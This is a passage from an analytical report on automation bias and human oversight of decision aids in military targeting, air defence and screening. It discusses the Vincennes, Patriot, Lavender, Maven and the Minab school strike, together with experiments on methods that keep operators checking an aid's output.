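Records are much less informative when the aid is a filter. In the example used for the formal models, the aid flagged 45 of 50 launchers and the analyst never opened the other images. If one of the five missed launchers were later discovered by chance, the unit's files would list 46 known launchers, 45 of them found by the aid. Anyone who consulted those files would estimate the aid's detection rate at 98%, when the true rate was 90%. More years of such files would reduce the random error in that estimate but would not correct its upward bias.

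The remedy is to check the aid against records that do not depend on it. Cancer registries provide these for breast screening, because a woman with a missed cancer usually falls ill and sees a doctor. Radar provides them for air traffic, since it records every pair of aircraft that come too close, with or without an alert. The hotline's records are weaker for this purpose because no investigator visited the families whose cases staff screened out, so a child in danger might never appear in the files unless somebody called again.

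Misses are harder to measure in airport baggage rooms, where officers see only the images that triggered an alarm. The TSA's figures for bags screened and bags opened measure workload but not misses. An alarm log could also show how long officers spend on each image and how many of the bags they open turn out to be harmless, but not what was in a bag that the scanner had cleared. If that bag held something forbidden and the flight landed safely, there would be nothing to record. Measuring misses would require searching a random sample of cleared bags, or using test bags with known contents that officers could not recognise as tests.

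Officers in such a room also lack their own evidence about the cases that the aid does not pick out. Having such evidence protected the hotline staff and the controllers.

The published accounts of Maven are similarly limited as evidence about intelligence analysts. They give numbers of users, staff and targets struck, and the opinions of people who know the system. A field study of how analysts check Maven's output would need to record which flagged and unflagged images they opened, how long they looked, what other evidence they consulted, and what was actually at each location. A research team with the right clearances could collect the first three from ordinary computer records.

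Confirmation is the hardest part of the record to obtain, because in intelligence work it usually comes from looking again, and people look again where they already suspect something. A launcher may also be discovered because it fires or a second source reports it. But if the aid missed a launcher that later drove off, the unit's record would show no error.

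## Accident inquiries and wartime reports

After an accident, investigators often learn what was really at the target, which routine intelligence records lack. They can then work backwards to find where the mistake began and who had a chance to catch it. One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can happen, and how. But because investigators already know what was at the target, a clue that operators saw among hundreds of others can look obvious to them.

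To judge whether operators relied too much on an aid, we need to know what it put forward, what they could check, how much time they had and what they did. This is fairly clear for two older air-defence accidents that had official inquiries, but much less clear for recent wars, where most of the evidence comes from unnamed people talking to reporters.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

In July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed nearly 300 people. The ship was one of the first to carry Aegis, a rule-based combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles towards them.

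In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis worked correctly and identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing. The crew reported a descending military aircraft, which would have been consistent with an attack.

The word "identified" may overstate what Aegis did. Kahn and colleagues themselves write that either a sailor or an automatic setting gives each radar track an identity, such as friend, unknown or hostile, based on its position, speed and reply to an electronic query. Aegis may therefore have displayed data that pointed to an airliner without displaying that conclusion, in which case the crew had no correct identification to reject.

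The crew could check the aircraft's altitude and transponder signal, and they radioed it but got no answer. They had very little time. The missiles hit the airliner about seven minutes after it took off, and the Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats throughout. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

The Vincennes crew reported that the aircraft was descending, as if their instruments showed this, when Aegis showed it climbing. People often cite this as a case of ignored automation, and Kahn and colleagues use it to illustrate a bias towards human judgement. It looks more like a misreading under stress, because someone who distrusted Aegis would have seen the climb and decided that the reading was wrong. Manzey's students similarly opened the readings that contradicted the aid but did not take them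 in.

The crew's expectations probably contributed. According to signal detection theory, a crew with good reason to expect an attack should accept weaker evidence of one. That would justify a lower threshold for firing, but it doesn't explain why the crew thought a climbing aircraft was descending.

The display made the mistake easier because the ship's large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Sailors had to compare successive altitude figures on a smaller screen. Navy doctrine may also have contributed. Kahn and colleagues quote a training manual that told sailors to assume a contact was an enemy if it had not sent the right reply and time was short. The manual dates from 1991, so it is weak evidence of what this crew had learned. But it shows that a navy could teach its sailors to doubt their equipment and still push them towards firing when they had no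 time to resolve the doubt.

The ship recorded its own data, so investigators could compare what Aegis registered with what people said at the time. No such comparison is public for any of the recent cases.

### Patriot, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Its rule-based software had misclassified both aircraft as threats.

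The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found that the Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile that homes in on radar, apparently heading straight for them. They sent an electronic query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The inquiry thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited.

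So this crew did check, but the check was poor. As with the rifle-mounted identification systems described earlier, a missing reply could mean either an enemy or a friend with faulty equipment.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. Kahn and colleagues report that the board blamed a series of failures, "some human and some machine", and criticised Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software as unsuited to the mission. Army guidance from 2002 had made automatic engagement the default because ballistic missiles leave little time to decide. Critics said the training emphasised rote drills over judgement.

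This doctrine suited a war with many missiles better than the one the Army fought. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had misclassified just one sortie in 4,500 as a missile, there would have been about as many false alarms as real attacks. A crew trained to trust the symbol on the screen would not have known how often it could be wrong.

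The usual reading of Patriot as a case of over-trust holds up better than the usual reading of the Vincennes, but much of the trust came from the organisation. In some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the shot. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who said that such a system, with inadequately trained staff, "is de facto a fully automated system". An operator who confirms within seconds, as her training and guidance direct, may have no personal tendency to over-trust machines. To find out whether she does, an investigator would have to compare crews who had the same training and saw the same symbol.

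Kahn and colleagues write that the Navy favoured human decisions while the Army favoured the system's, and conclude that neither policy is fail-safe. The two accidents support this conclusion but can't show which policy is safer, because nobody has counted how often crews under each policy faced a similar choice and chose correctly.

### Lavender and accepted errors

Lavender is an Israeli system that, according to *+972 Magazine*, marked people in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas whom the military could then bomb. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) summarises the magazine's account that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" early in the war, despite evidence that the system was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

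Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that they spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one officer could approve 1,000 names in under six hours, compared with 1,000 hours if each name took an hour. If 10% of the names were wrong, about 100 of those people would not be militants, and the check would catch only the women among them.

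The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described its systems as tools that help analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said that analysts examine each target independently. The officers spoke anonymously and may have seen only part of the process, while the army has an interest in defending its own conduct. Records of how long each approval took and how many names officers rejected would resolve much of the dispute, but neither side has published any.

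Even if the officers' account is right, they may not have suffered from automation bias. They say the army authorised the use of Lavender's lists after checking a sample and finding that about 90% of the names were correct. An officer could know that about one name in ten was wrong and still approve the list because commanders had accepted that error rate. Training him to be more sceptical would change little if he had orders to approve the names and no time to examine them.

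Later reporting has focused more on the risks commanders were willing to accept. In December 2024, *The New York Times* reported that an order at the start of the war let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike. This limit on harm to bystanders was separate from the risk that the target himself was the wrong person, but commanders set the accepted level of both risks before an operator saw any name.

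A commander's order can also reflect too much trust in the system. A commander who accepts a 10% error rate after one check may underestimate the error rate of later lists, especially if staff lower the system's threshold to get more names. The bias would then be the commander's, and an experiment on the officers who approve the names would not detect it. To tell the explanations apart, an investigator would need the order, the officers' estimates of the error rate, and a record of what happened to those who refused.

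### Maven and the first day of the Iran war

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran. Summers writes in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (2026) that Maven Smart System, running Anthropic's AI model Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets. The fullest account of how it did so is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times.

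According to that account, Maven was used between the first intelligence inputs and the later stages of review. In earlier conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, including how well each one served the operation's aims. People involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation said Maven cut much of this work to several minutes.

These accounts establish that Maven helped to assemble and rank proposals, but they don't show how many of the 1,000 targets the software detected and how many came from existing military lists. The difference affects where to look for errors, since a wrong target could come from a false detection or from an old database mistake that the software passed on.

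The pace of the strikes is also poor evidence of how long people spent on each target. A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but staff had chosen many of the targets beforehand, and several people could work at once.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

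The site was already listed in American databases as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility, because the school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Officials told Bloomberg that the site was entered into Maven with this classification, along with other potential targets, and was among those recommended for the first day. Maven therefore doesn't seem to have discovered the site, though it may have helped move it up the list. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, which draws on reports about the Pentagon's investigation, says there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or independently chose the school.

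People could have checked the classification against a good deal of evidence. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In 2019, an American analyst noticed changes and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

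The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a finding by *The New York Times* that targeting officials relied on satellite imagery about seven years old, which did not show the school. This seems to conflict with the commercial images, because a picture from 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch. The official image may have been older or less clear than reported, or it may have shown the building but nobody recognised it as a school.

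The time spent on this target is not public. Officials said the demand for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalise targets. Centcom, which carried out the strike, had also cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one. No member of such a team reviewed the site, partly because of the lack of staff and partly because of a decision to leave them out of planning. Their review had become routine but was not compulsory, and it is unclear whether it would have caught the mistake.

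According to the officials, some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. People in the experiments also trusted an aid when it gave no warning, but that aid was designed to find the things it sometimes missed. Maven may not have been designed to give the warning that some personnel apparently expected from it at Minab. If so, the absence of a warning was no evidence that a site was a genuine target.

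Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. A person familiar with the work said that the company has given Maven tools since the strike to re-check the intelligence behind a target, and that these tools had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that the earlier version lacked such tools or had weaker ones. Staff would still need to know how many anomalies the new version misses to judge how far to trust it when it flags nothing.

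Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders have traditionally all helped review targets. Suppose six people review a target, and each has an even chance of spotting a wrong classification. About 1.6% of errors will get past all six if they work from separate evidence, but up to 50% could if they all rely on the same database entry. Adding reviewers is therefore a weak safeguard unless at least one of them looks at something new, such as a recent image of the site.

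The United States has published no findings. The most detailed official conclusion comes from a United Nations fact-finding mission, which said in September 2026 that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. According to the Los Angeles Times, the mission found that the United States had not met its obligation to take every feasible step to confirm that the school was a military target. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* quotes the White House's reply, which attacked the UN's Human Rights Council and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

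Officials have described the Pentagon's report as nearly complete for several months. But an October 2026 Straits Times article, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, says that top officials intend to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. The article also quotes a Pentagon official as saying that the investigation is still under way.

Almost everything known about Maven's part in the strike therefore comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, even though many outlets have repeated it. Those sources took part in the investigation, so they were in a position to know. Readers can't tell what the sources left out, or whether the full report gives over-reliance on AI as much weight as it gives the old database entry and the staff cuts.

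### The report on a Chinese ship

An AI error nearly caused a different kind of disaster that spring, during the same war. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN that an intelligence report had described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

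This was an error of analysis, not triage, since the chatbot wasn't sorting ships to help people decide which to examine. It still matters for verification because the people who received the report could not easily see where its conclusion came from. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that military decision-makers are used to treating that kind of document as reliable. A reader would normally take the standard format as a sign that an analyst had weighed the evidence.

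Shortly before the operation, officials checked the source. They found out how the analyst had produced the report and that it was wrong about the cargo, and the boarding did not go ahead. By then, military aircraft were already in the air. Even a check that takes days would be worth the delay when the alternative is a possible clash with China. The published accounts don't give the reason for this check, so outsiders can't tell whether it was a routine safeguard or luck.

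Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reports how many of CNN's sources supported each detail. Four said the military moved to intercept the ship, and two said armed personnel were preparing to board it. Only one called the AI-generated report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not comment. The evidence for an aborted operation is therefore quite good, but the claim that the report almost started a war is one person's opinion.

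Keating considers the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That is too confident, because he also says nobody has explained exactly how the analyst used AI. The analyst may have accepted its answer without looking further, or checked it against other documents and misunderstood them.

Pressure to work fast could also explain it. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account of CNN's story, reports that some older intelligence officials think AI has pushed analysts to produce and share reports more quickly. Several sources said that younger analysts are more inclined to trust the tools. The claim about younger analysts is plausible, but it comes from older colleagues' impressions, and laboratory evidence on experience is mixed.

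### One known error and an unknown number of targets

One school among 1,000 targets does not establish a first-day error rate of 0.1%. Minab became known because the victims were children and the missile fragments were recognisably American. If the same process had sent a missile into an empty warehouse, the mistake might never have come to light, so the count of errors is a minimum. The number to divide by is also unknown, because some of the 1,000 targets may have had little to do with Maven's recommendations.

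One failure, however terrible, does not prove that the aid makes targeting less accurate. The false classification of the school was years older than the war, and staff preparing the list by hand might have taken it from the same database. American forces also made such errors before the Pentagon put Maven at the centre of its operations. In August 2021, a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to question their data. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about where the data came from.

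A fair comparison would need targets prepared with and without the aid, from the same intelligence and in the same amount of time, and knowledge of what each target really was. An inquiry into a single accident cannot provide that comparison. In the older cases, too, nobody knows whether a Patriot crew without the software would have spared the Tornado, or how many real missiles such a crew would have let through.

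The number of wrong strikes depends on the number of targets as well as the error rate. CSIS attributed a tenfold increase in targets to Maven. Even if the aid had halved the share of targets that were wrong, there would be five times as many wrong strikes. The aid would then have made targeting more accurate while also leading to more mistakes.

### Whether approval shows control

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The cases support this argument. A person confirmed the shot in some of the Patriot incidents. If *+972*'s sources are right, a person also approved each of Lavender's targets, and at Minab the site passed through several stages of review.

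An approval is evidence that someone had the formal power to stop the attack. To show that the approver controlled it, an army would also have to show that she had time to examine the recommendation, evidence from outside the aid, and a realistic option to refuse. A record of refusals would help. If she had approved 1,000 recommendations and refused none, either the recommendations were extremely good or her approval made no difference.

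It is also unclear who is responsible for setting such conditions. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, intelligence experts told CNN that parts of the American government use different tools and safety standards, with no common standard for verifying what AI produces.

Supporters of AI in targeting reply that faster analysis can free people's time for judgement. Summers, making a related case, accepts that Western armed forces can't keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, but thinks they should redesign it and use the same technology to improve it. He points out that under British targeting doctrine, a policy adviser considers whether the military should carry out a strike that would be lawful. People could spend longer on questions like this, which have no fixed answer, if software did the sorting.

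Whether they would have longer depends on how many more targets commanders ask for. Suppose a team has 80 hours of staff time before an operation. Preparing each target takes 30 minutes by hand or one minute with an aid, and the team spends the rest of its time checking. (These numbers are invented.)

| How the team works | Targets | Hours left for checking | Checking time per target |
|---|---|---|---|
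| By hand | 100 | 30 | 18 minutes |
| With the aid | 100 | 78 | 47 minutes |
| With the aid | 250 | 76 | 18 minutes |
| With the aid | 1,000 | 63 | 4 minutes |

With the same 100 targets, the aid more than doubles the time for judgement, as its supporters say. The gain disappears at about 250 targets, and at 1,000 the team has less than a quarter of the time per target it had without the aid. Accounts of the first day in Iran are closer to the last row, since officials described a much larger assault, less time to finalise targets and fewer people to check for civilians. Political and military leaders made those decisions, and they could have used the same software to prepare a shorter list and had staff look at a recent image of every site on it.

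## Tests of ways to keep people checking

People who have time to check a recommendation may still not check it. Researchers have tried making operators answer before they see the aid's output, holding them responsible for the result, warning them about errors and explaining the aid's reasoning. In most of these tests, people could see every case, so the results are more informative about wrong flags than about cases that nobody opens.

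### Answering before the aid does

People who study the evidence and give their own answer before seeing the aid's should find it easier to notice when the aid is wrong. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw an AI's answers from the start. The other eight gave provisional answers before seeing the AI's, and could then change their own. The researchers judged accuracy against the majority view of 10 to 13 experts who had labelled the images earlier.

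| | AI shown from the start | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Findings reported when the AI flagged them | 71% | 65% |
| Findings reported when the AI did not flag them | 7% | 8% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Wrong flags accepted* | 41% | 36% |
| Real findings missed when the AI missed them* | 27% | 25% |

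(*Only for the types of finding on which the researchers expected experts to agree most.)

Answering before they saw the AI's output made the radiologists less likely to follow its flags. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding but added a red flag only at 60% or above. A finding that scores 61% is hardly more likely to be real than one that scores 59%, and the radiologists could see both scores, so the flag added almost no information. Yet the chance of reporting a finding jumped by 24 percentage points at the 60% line among those who saw the AI from the start, and by 11 points among those who answered first. An ideal user would show almost no jump, so the jump is better evidence of over-reliance than a count of wrong flags accepted.

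The benefit for accuracy is much less certain. With so few radiologists, the differences in the last three rows of the table could easily be due to chance, and the one for missed findings is tiny. Answering first also made people less likely to accept good advice. If we take the table's figures at face value, it cost 2 points of accuracy when the AI was right and gained 4 when it was wrong, so it would pay off only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. This AI was wrong on 6% of all findings. (The calculation treats every error as equally bad. If accepting a wrong flag could kill someone, answering first might be worthwhile with a much better AI.)

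The veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answers rarely changed their minds. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, or 5% of those that differed from the AI's, according to Fogliato and colleagues. To find the differences, they had to look through 33 answers for every X-ray. In the German breast-screening study, the AI rarely gave warnings, and radiologists changed their verdict after 48% of them. People may be much more willing to reconsider if the software interrupts them only for a serious disagreement, though the two studies differed in many other ways.

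Fogliato and colleagues also asked the radiologists when they would want a second opinion from a colleague. When radiologists saw a critical finding that the AI hadn't flagged, those shown the AI's answer from the start wanted a second opinion 22% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had answered first. But when both the radiologist and the AI reported a finding, those shown the AI's answer from the start wanted one less often (1% compared with 3%). Seeing the AI's answer early seems to have encouraged radiologists to check when they disagreed with it and discouraged them when they agreed. Agreement includes cases where a wrong flag has already persuaded the radiologist.

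Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, but the times varied so much that the study could have missed a one-minute slowdown from answering first. The radiologists who answered first did feel slower. They found the AI useful for 17% of X-rays, compared with 36% in the other group, and were somewhat less willing to use it at work.

Earlier experiments with members of the public had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one in which answering before seeing the advice reduced reliance on wrong advice, another in which it slightly improved predictions, and a third, by some of the same researchers, that found no difference.

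Hiding a triage aid's label achieves little when an analyst opens images from a list of flagged ones, because she already knows what the aid concluded. If she had to judge all 10,000 images before seeing any flags, she would spend the full 83 hours and the aid would save her no time. Having people answer before they see the aid's advice therefore suits aids that advise on cases people would read anyway. If the aid filters images, this method cannot protect against omission errors unless the list also includes some unflagged images.

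### Responsibility and warnings

People may check more carefully if they expect to answer for their mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000, in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, using a flight simulation and an older, rule-based aid. Students whom they held accountable for overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds, omission and commission. They also checked the aid's advice more, according to the summary by Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*

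Kupfer's team tried to produce a similar effect in hiring. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, supposedly with AI. For each job, the researchers had made it overrate two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrate one whose academic title it failed to recognise. Participants had up to ten minutes for each job and could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages. The software recorded which pages they opened and for how long.

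One group received only basic instructions. Another also read that similar systems make errors and that they should check all the relevant information. A third read that European data-protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their choices afterwards.

The message about responsibility made people feel more responsible, but they didn't check significantly more or choose better applicants. This seems to contradict Skitka's result. One explanation from Kupfer and colleagues is that people in experiments already expect someone to evaluate them, so a reminder adds little. They also cite research in which accountability improved performance when people had to answer for how they decided, but not when they had to answer for the outcome. Skitka's result doesn't fit that distinction neatly, because the people in that study were accountable for accuracy,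 which is an outcome.

The warning about errors increased checking by some measures. For the first job, people who read the warning opened an average of 15 detailed pages about applicants' education, abilities and personality, compared with 8 in the group with basic instructions. For the second job, the warned group spent longer on transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot. Four of the 18 comparisons between these two groups showed a significant difference.

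The extra checking didn't produce significantly better choices. For each job, the warned group chose an average of 4.39 suitable applicants out of five, while the group with basic instructions averaged 4.10 for the first job and 4.46 for the second. But the warned group rated its own decisions higher, so the warning may have made people more confident without making them more accurate.

The chatbot transcripts help to explain this, because none of the planted errors could be found there. In the second job, the warning mainly led people to open pages that couldn't help them catch the dashboard's mistakes. In the first job, the warned group opened more pages but spent no more time on them. The average times on all the pages below the first screen add up to 231 seconds for the warned group and 310 for the other, though that difference could be due to chance. Some people in the warned group may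 have opened pages without taking much in, like the students in Manzey's experiment who opened the right readings and still missed the fault.

People who opened more pages tended to choose better applicants when all the groups were combined. Checking may not have caused the better choices, because conscientious people might both check more and judge better. The task was also rather easy, which left little room for a warning to help. Kupfer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that informing people about system errors is important for decision quality. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a warning takes little time and can increase checking. It can't show whether a warning works better against wrong flags or wrong omissions, because the score combined the overrated and underrated applicants.

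The researchers also showed half the participants a dashboard with one overall percentage for each applicant, and the other half a dashboard with separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Those with the single percentage left the first screen sooner, but they checked the other pages just as much and chose equally well. This weakly supports Kupfer and colleagues' advice to avoid such summary scores.

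Outside the laboratory, accountability probably works better against commission errors than omission errors. An officer who approves a strike on a school may face an inquiry, but if an analyst never opens the image that shows a launcher, there may be no record that she missed anything. Kahn and colleagues also cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same.

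Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists could write down their reasons when they disagree with a confident AI about a critical finding. This might make them reconsider before rejecting good advice, but it also makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. People in the annotation experiment corrected fewer wrong suggestions when corrections took extra effort, so requiring written reasons only for refusals could lead to more wrong approvals in a targeting cell. Asking for a sentence about the outside evidence behind each approval would remove that incentive. At 30 seconds a sentence, this would add at most about four and a half hours to the nine that the analyst needs to read her 543 flagged images.

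### Explanations that make checking cheaper

In a 2021 study of people working with AI, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. Many designers hope that explanations will help people catch an AI's mistakes, but people may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent.

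Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that the effect of explanations depends on how much effort it takes to check the AI's answer. They asked people to solve mazes with the help of a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. When the maze was hard, people relied less on wrong answers if the AI also highlighted its route. Following the highlighted line to see whether it went through a wall was much quicker than solving the maze. With easy mazes, the highlighted route made little difference, because solving the maze was about as easy as checking the answer.

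The same reasoning applies to a flagged satellite image. A box around the suspected launcher lets the analyst go straight to the object and look at its shape. A paragraph about why the image is "consistent with missile activity" takes longer to read and still leaves her to find the object. Both come from the aid, so neither fully verifies the flag, but the box makes it easier to start checking.

Explanations are much less useful for unflagged images. The analyst can check a claim that an image contains a launcher by looking in one place, but to check a claim that it contains none, she has to search the whole image, which is the work she wanted the aid to do. An aid could report that cloud covered 40% of an image, or that its training data included no terrain of this type. Such warnings would show her which unflagged images most need checking, though not whether they contain a launcher.

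Some of the most useful explanations may be plain facts about the data. In Allegheny County, a list of the records behind each risk score would have shown hotline staff the false zeros. For a site such as the school in Minab, the aid could show the date someone last confirmed the site's classification and the date of the newest image they used. An officer can read both dates in a few seconds and ask for a new image if they are old. Nobody has published a test of this with targeting staff. The maze results make it reasonable to infer that it would help, but they don't prove it.

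### Planted test items

Airports use software called threat image projection to keep baggage screeners alert. It inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener has to respond as if the threat were real, and then the software reveals that it was a test. This makes targets less rare, gives screeners feedback and shows supervisors how often each person catches a planted item.

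An imagery unit could do the same with launchers. Suppose the analyst opens a random 10% of her 9,457 unflagged images, or 946, which contain half a real launcher on average. She would need about 40 such samples to find 20 real launchers. Her supervisor could instead add 20 images with planted launchers to a single sample, and she would need only ten more minutes to read them. If she catches 16, her detection rate for planted launchers is 80%, although with so few tests the true rate could be from about 56% to 94%. After ten samples with similar results, the range would narrow to about 74% to 85%.

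The tests measure different things depending on where the supervisor inserts them. If the supervisor adds launchers to the unflagged images after the aid has sorted them, the test is whether the analyst looks at those images and recognises the launchers. If the supervisor adds launchers to the satellite images before the aid runs, this tests the aid as well. Putting false flags on empty images tests whether the analyst accepts wrong flags. A unit would probably need more than one type of test, because the students in Bahner's training experiment became more careful only about the kind of failure they had experienced.

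Kupfer and colleagues recommend deliberately programming errors into decision aids and pointing them out when people overlook them, but their experiment didn't test this. Some indirect support comes from David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, whom Kahn and colleagues quote as concluding that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Planted errors would make a very accurate aid seem more variable without making it perform worse.

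Planted test items also have drawbacks. If they make launchers seem more common than they are, the analyst will tend to report launchers on weaker evidence, which means more false reports to follow up. She may also learn to recognise the fakes, for example by a slightly wrong shadow, and become good at catching tests instead of launchers. A baggage screener who catches a fake gun loses a few seconds, but a false target left in a live targeting system by mistake could lead to a strike on a real place. Running the tests on a separate copy of the system would be safer, though operators might then realise they were being tested.

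Planted items cover only the cases their designers thought of. If the enemy has started hiding launchers in grain trailers, the analyst could catch every planted launcher while she and the aid both missed all the real ones.

### Opening a random sample of unflagged cases

A random sample of the images the aid passed over can include targets that nobody expected. The calculations in the section on formal models show that a single sample finds few misses, and that results become informative when a unit combines many samples. The two methods therefore reveal different failures:

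| Failure | Planted items | Random sample of unflagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| The operator doesn't look properly | Yes | Only if a second person reads the same images |
| The aid misses a familiar kind of target | Only if planted before the aid runs | Yes, but slowly |
| The aid misses a new kind of target | No | Yes, if the person checking can recognise it |
| The image is out of date or hides the target | No | Only if the person checking uses other evidence |

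A unit can also combine them to estimate how many launchers the aid misses:

estimated misses = launchers found in the sample / (share of unflagged images sampled × operator's detection rate)

If the analyst finds four launchers in 10% samples from ten batches, and she detects 80% of planted launchers, the estimate is 4 / (0.1 × 0.8) = 50 missed launchers, or five per batch. But launchers that the aid missed are likely to be harder to see than planted ones. If she recognises only 40% of them, the same four finds would mean about ten missed launchers per batch. The estimate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. A unit could improve it by checking some of the sampled locations with radar or a later image.

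The analyst may read the sampled images less carefully if they arrive in a folder labelled "unflagged", because she will expect to find nothing. The unit could instead mix them with the flagged images and show her whether the aid had flagged each one only after she gives her first answer. She wouldn't have to open all 10,000 images to do this. Reading the 543 flagged images and the 946 sampled ones would take about 17 hours, as in the earlier example, or nearly 25 if she spent a full minute on each because she couldn't tell them apart. Even 25 hours is less than a third of the time she would need without the aid.

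Someone needs to protect the time set aside for random checking. It finds few targets, so a commander with a backlog will be tempted to cancel it, and nobody will notice any immediate harm if that happens. A separate audit team with its own staff would be harder to divert than an analyst who also has to clear the queue.

### What official texts ask for

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023, and nearly 60 countries supported it by October 2024. Kahn and colleagues quote its recommendation that states train people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its capabilities and limits, partly "to mitigate the risk of automation bias".

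A United Nations group of government experts on autonomous weapons went further in its provisional text of May 2025, asking states to "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". US Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for realistic testing, trained operators and interfaces they can readily understand. But it covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it may not apply to software that only sorts images or recommends targets.

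The evidence only partly supports the Declaration's emphasis on training. Kupfer's written warning increased some checking but didn't improve decisions, and a lecture about an aid's limits is closer to that warning than to training in which people see the aid fail. Even training that shows failures may not carry over to failures it leaves out. A state could therefore follow the Declaration and still have operators who never open an unflagged image.

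The UN text is closer to what the evidence supports, because detecting automation bias requires a record of what people check. Planted items and logs of opened images could provide one. But the text doesn't specify a measure, and "as much as possible" lets each state decide how much is enough. The American directive's requirement for realistic testing could also help if the tests included rare failures and tired operators, and if testers measured what people checked as well as whether the machine worked.

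The state of the research partly justifies this vagueness. Kahn and colleagues write that states are still working out which techniques are most effective. The experiments here don't justify requiring any single technique, but they do justify requiring armed forces to measure the results of the techniques they use.

### Who would do the checking at the Pentagon

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Its report of 14 October 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*, examined how the Pentagon implements its own Responsible AI policy. The policy rests on ethical principles from 2020 and six broad priorities, or tenets, from 2021. A 2022 plan turned these into 64 tasks. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer oversees the policy, while the armed services and defence agencies are responsible for carrying it out.

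The Responsible AI Division, which supports this work, had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks remained incomplete. A council where parts of the Pentagon discuss problems with Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter defining its duties or how often it should meet. GAO recommended that the Pentagon write a charter and address the staffing needs, and the Pentagon agreed with both recommendations.

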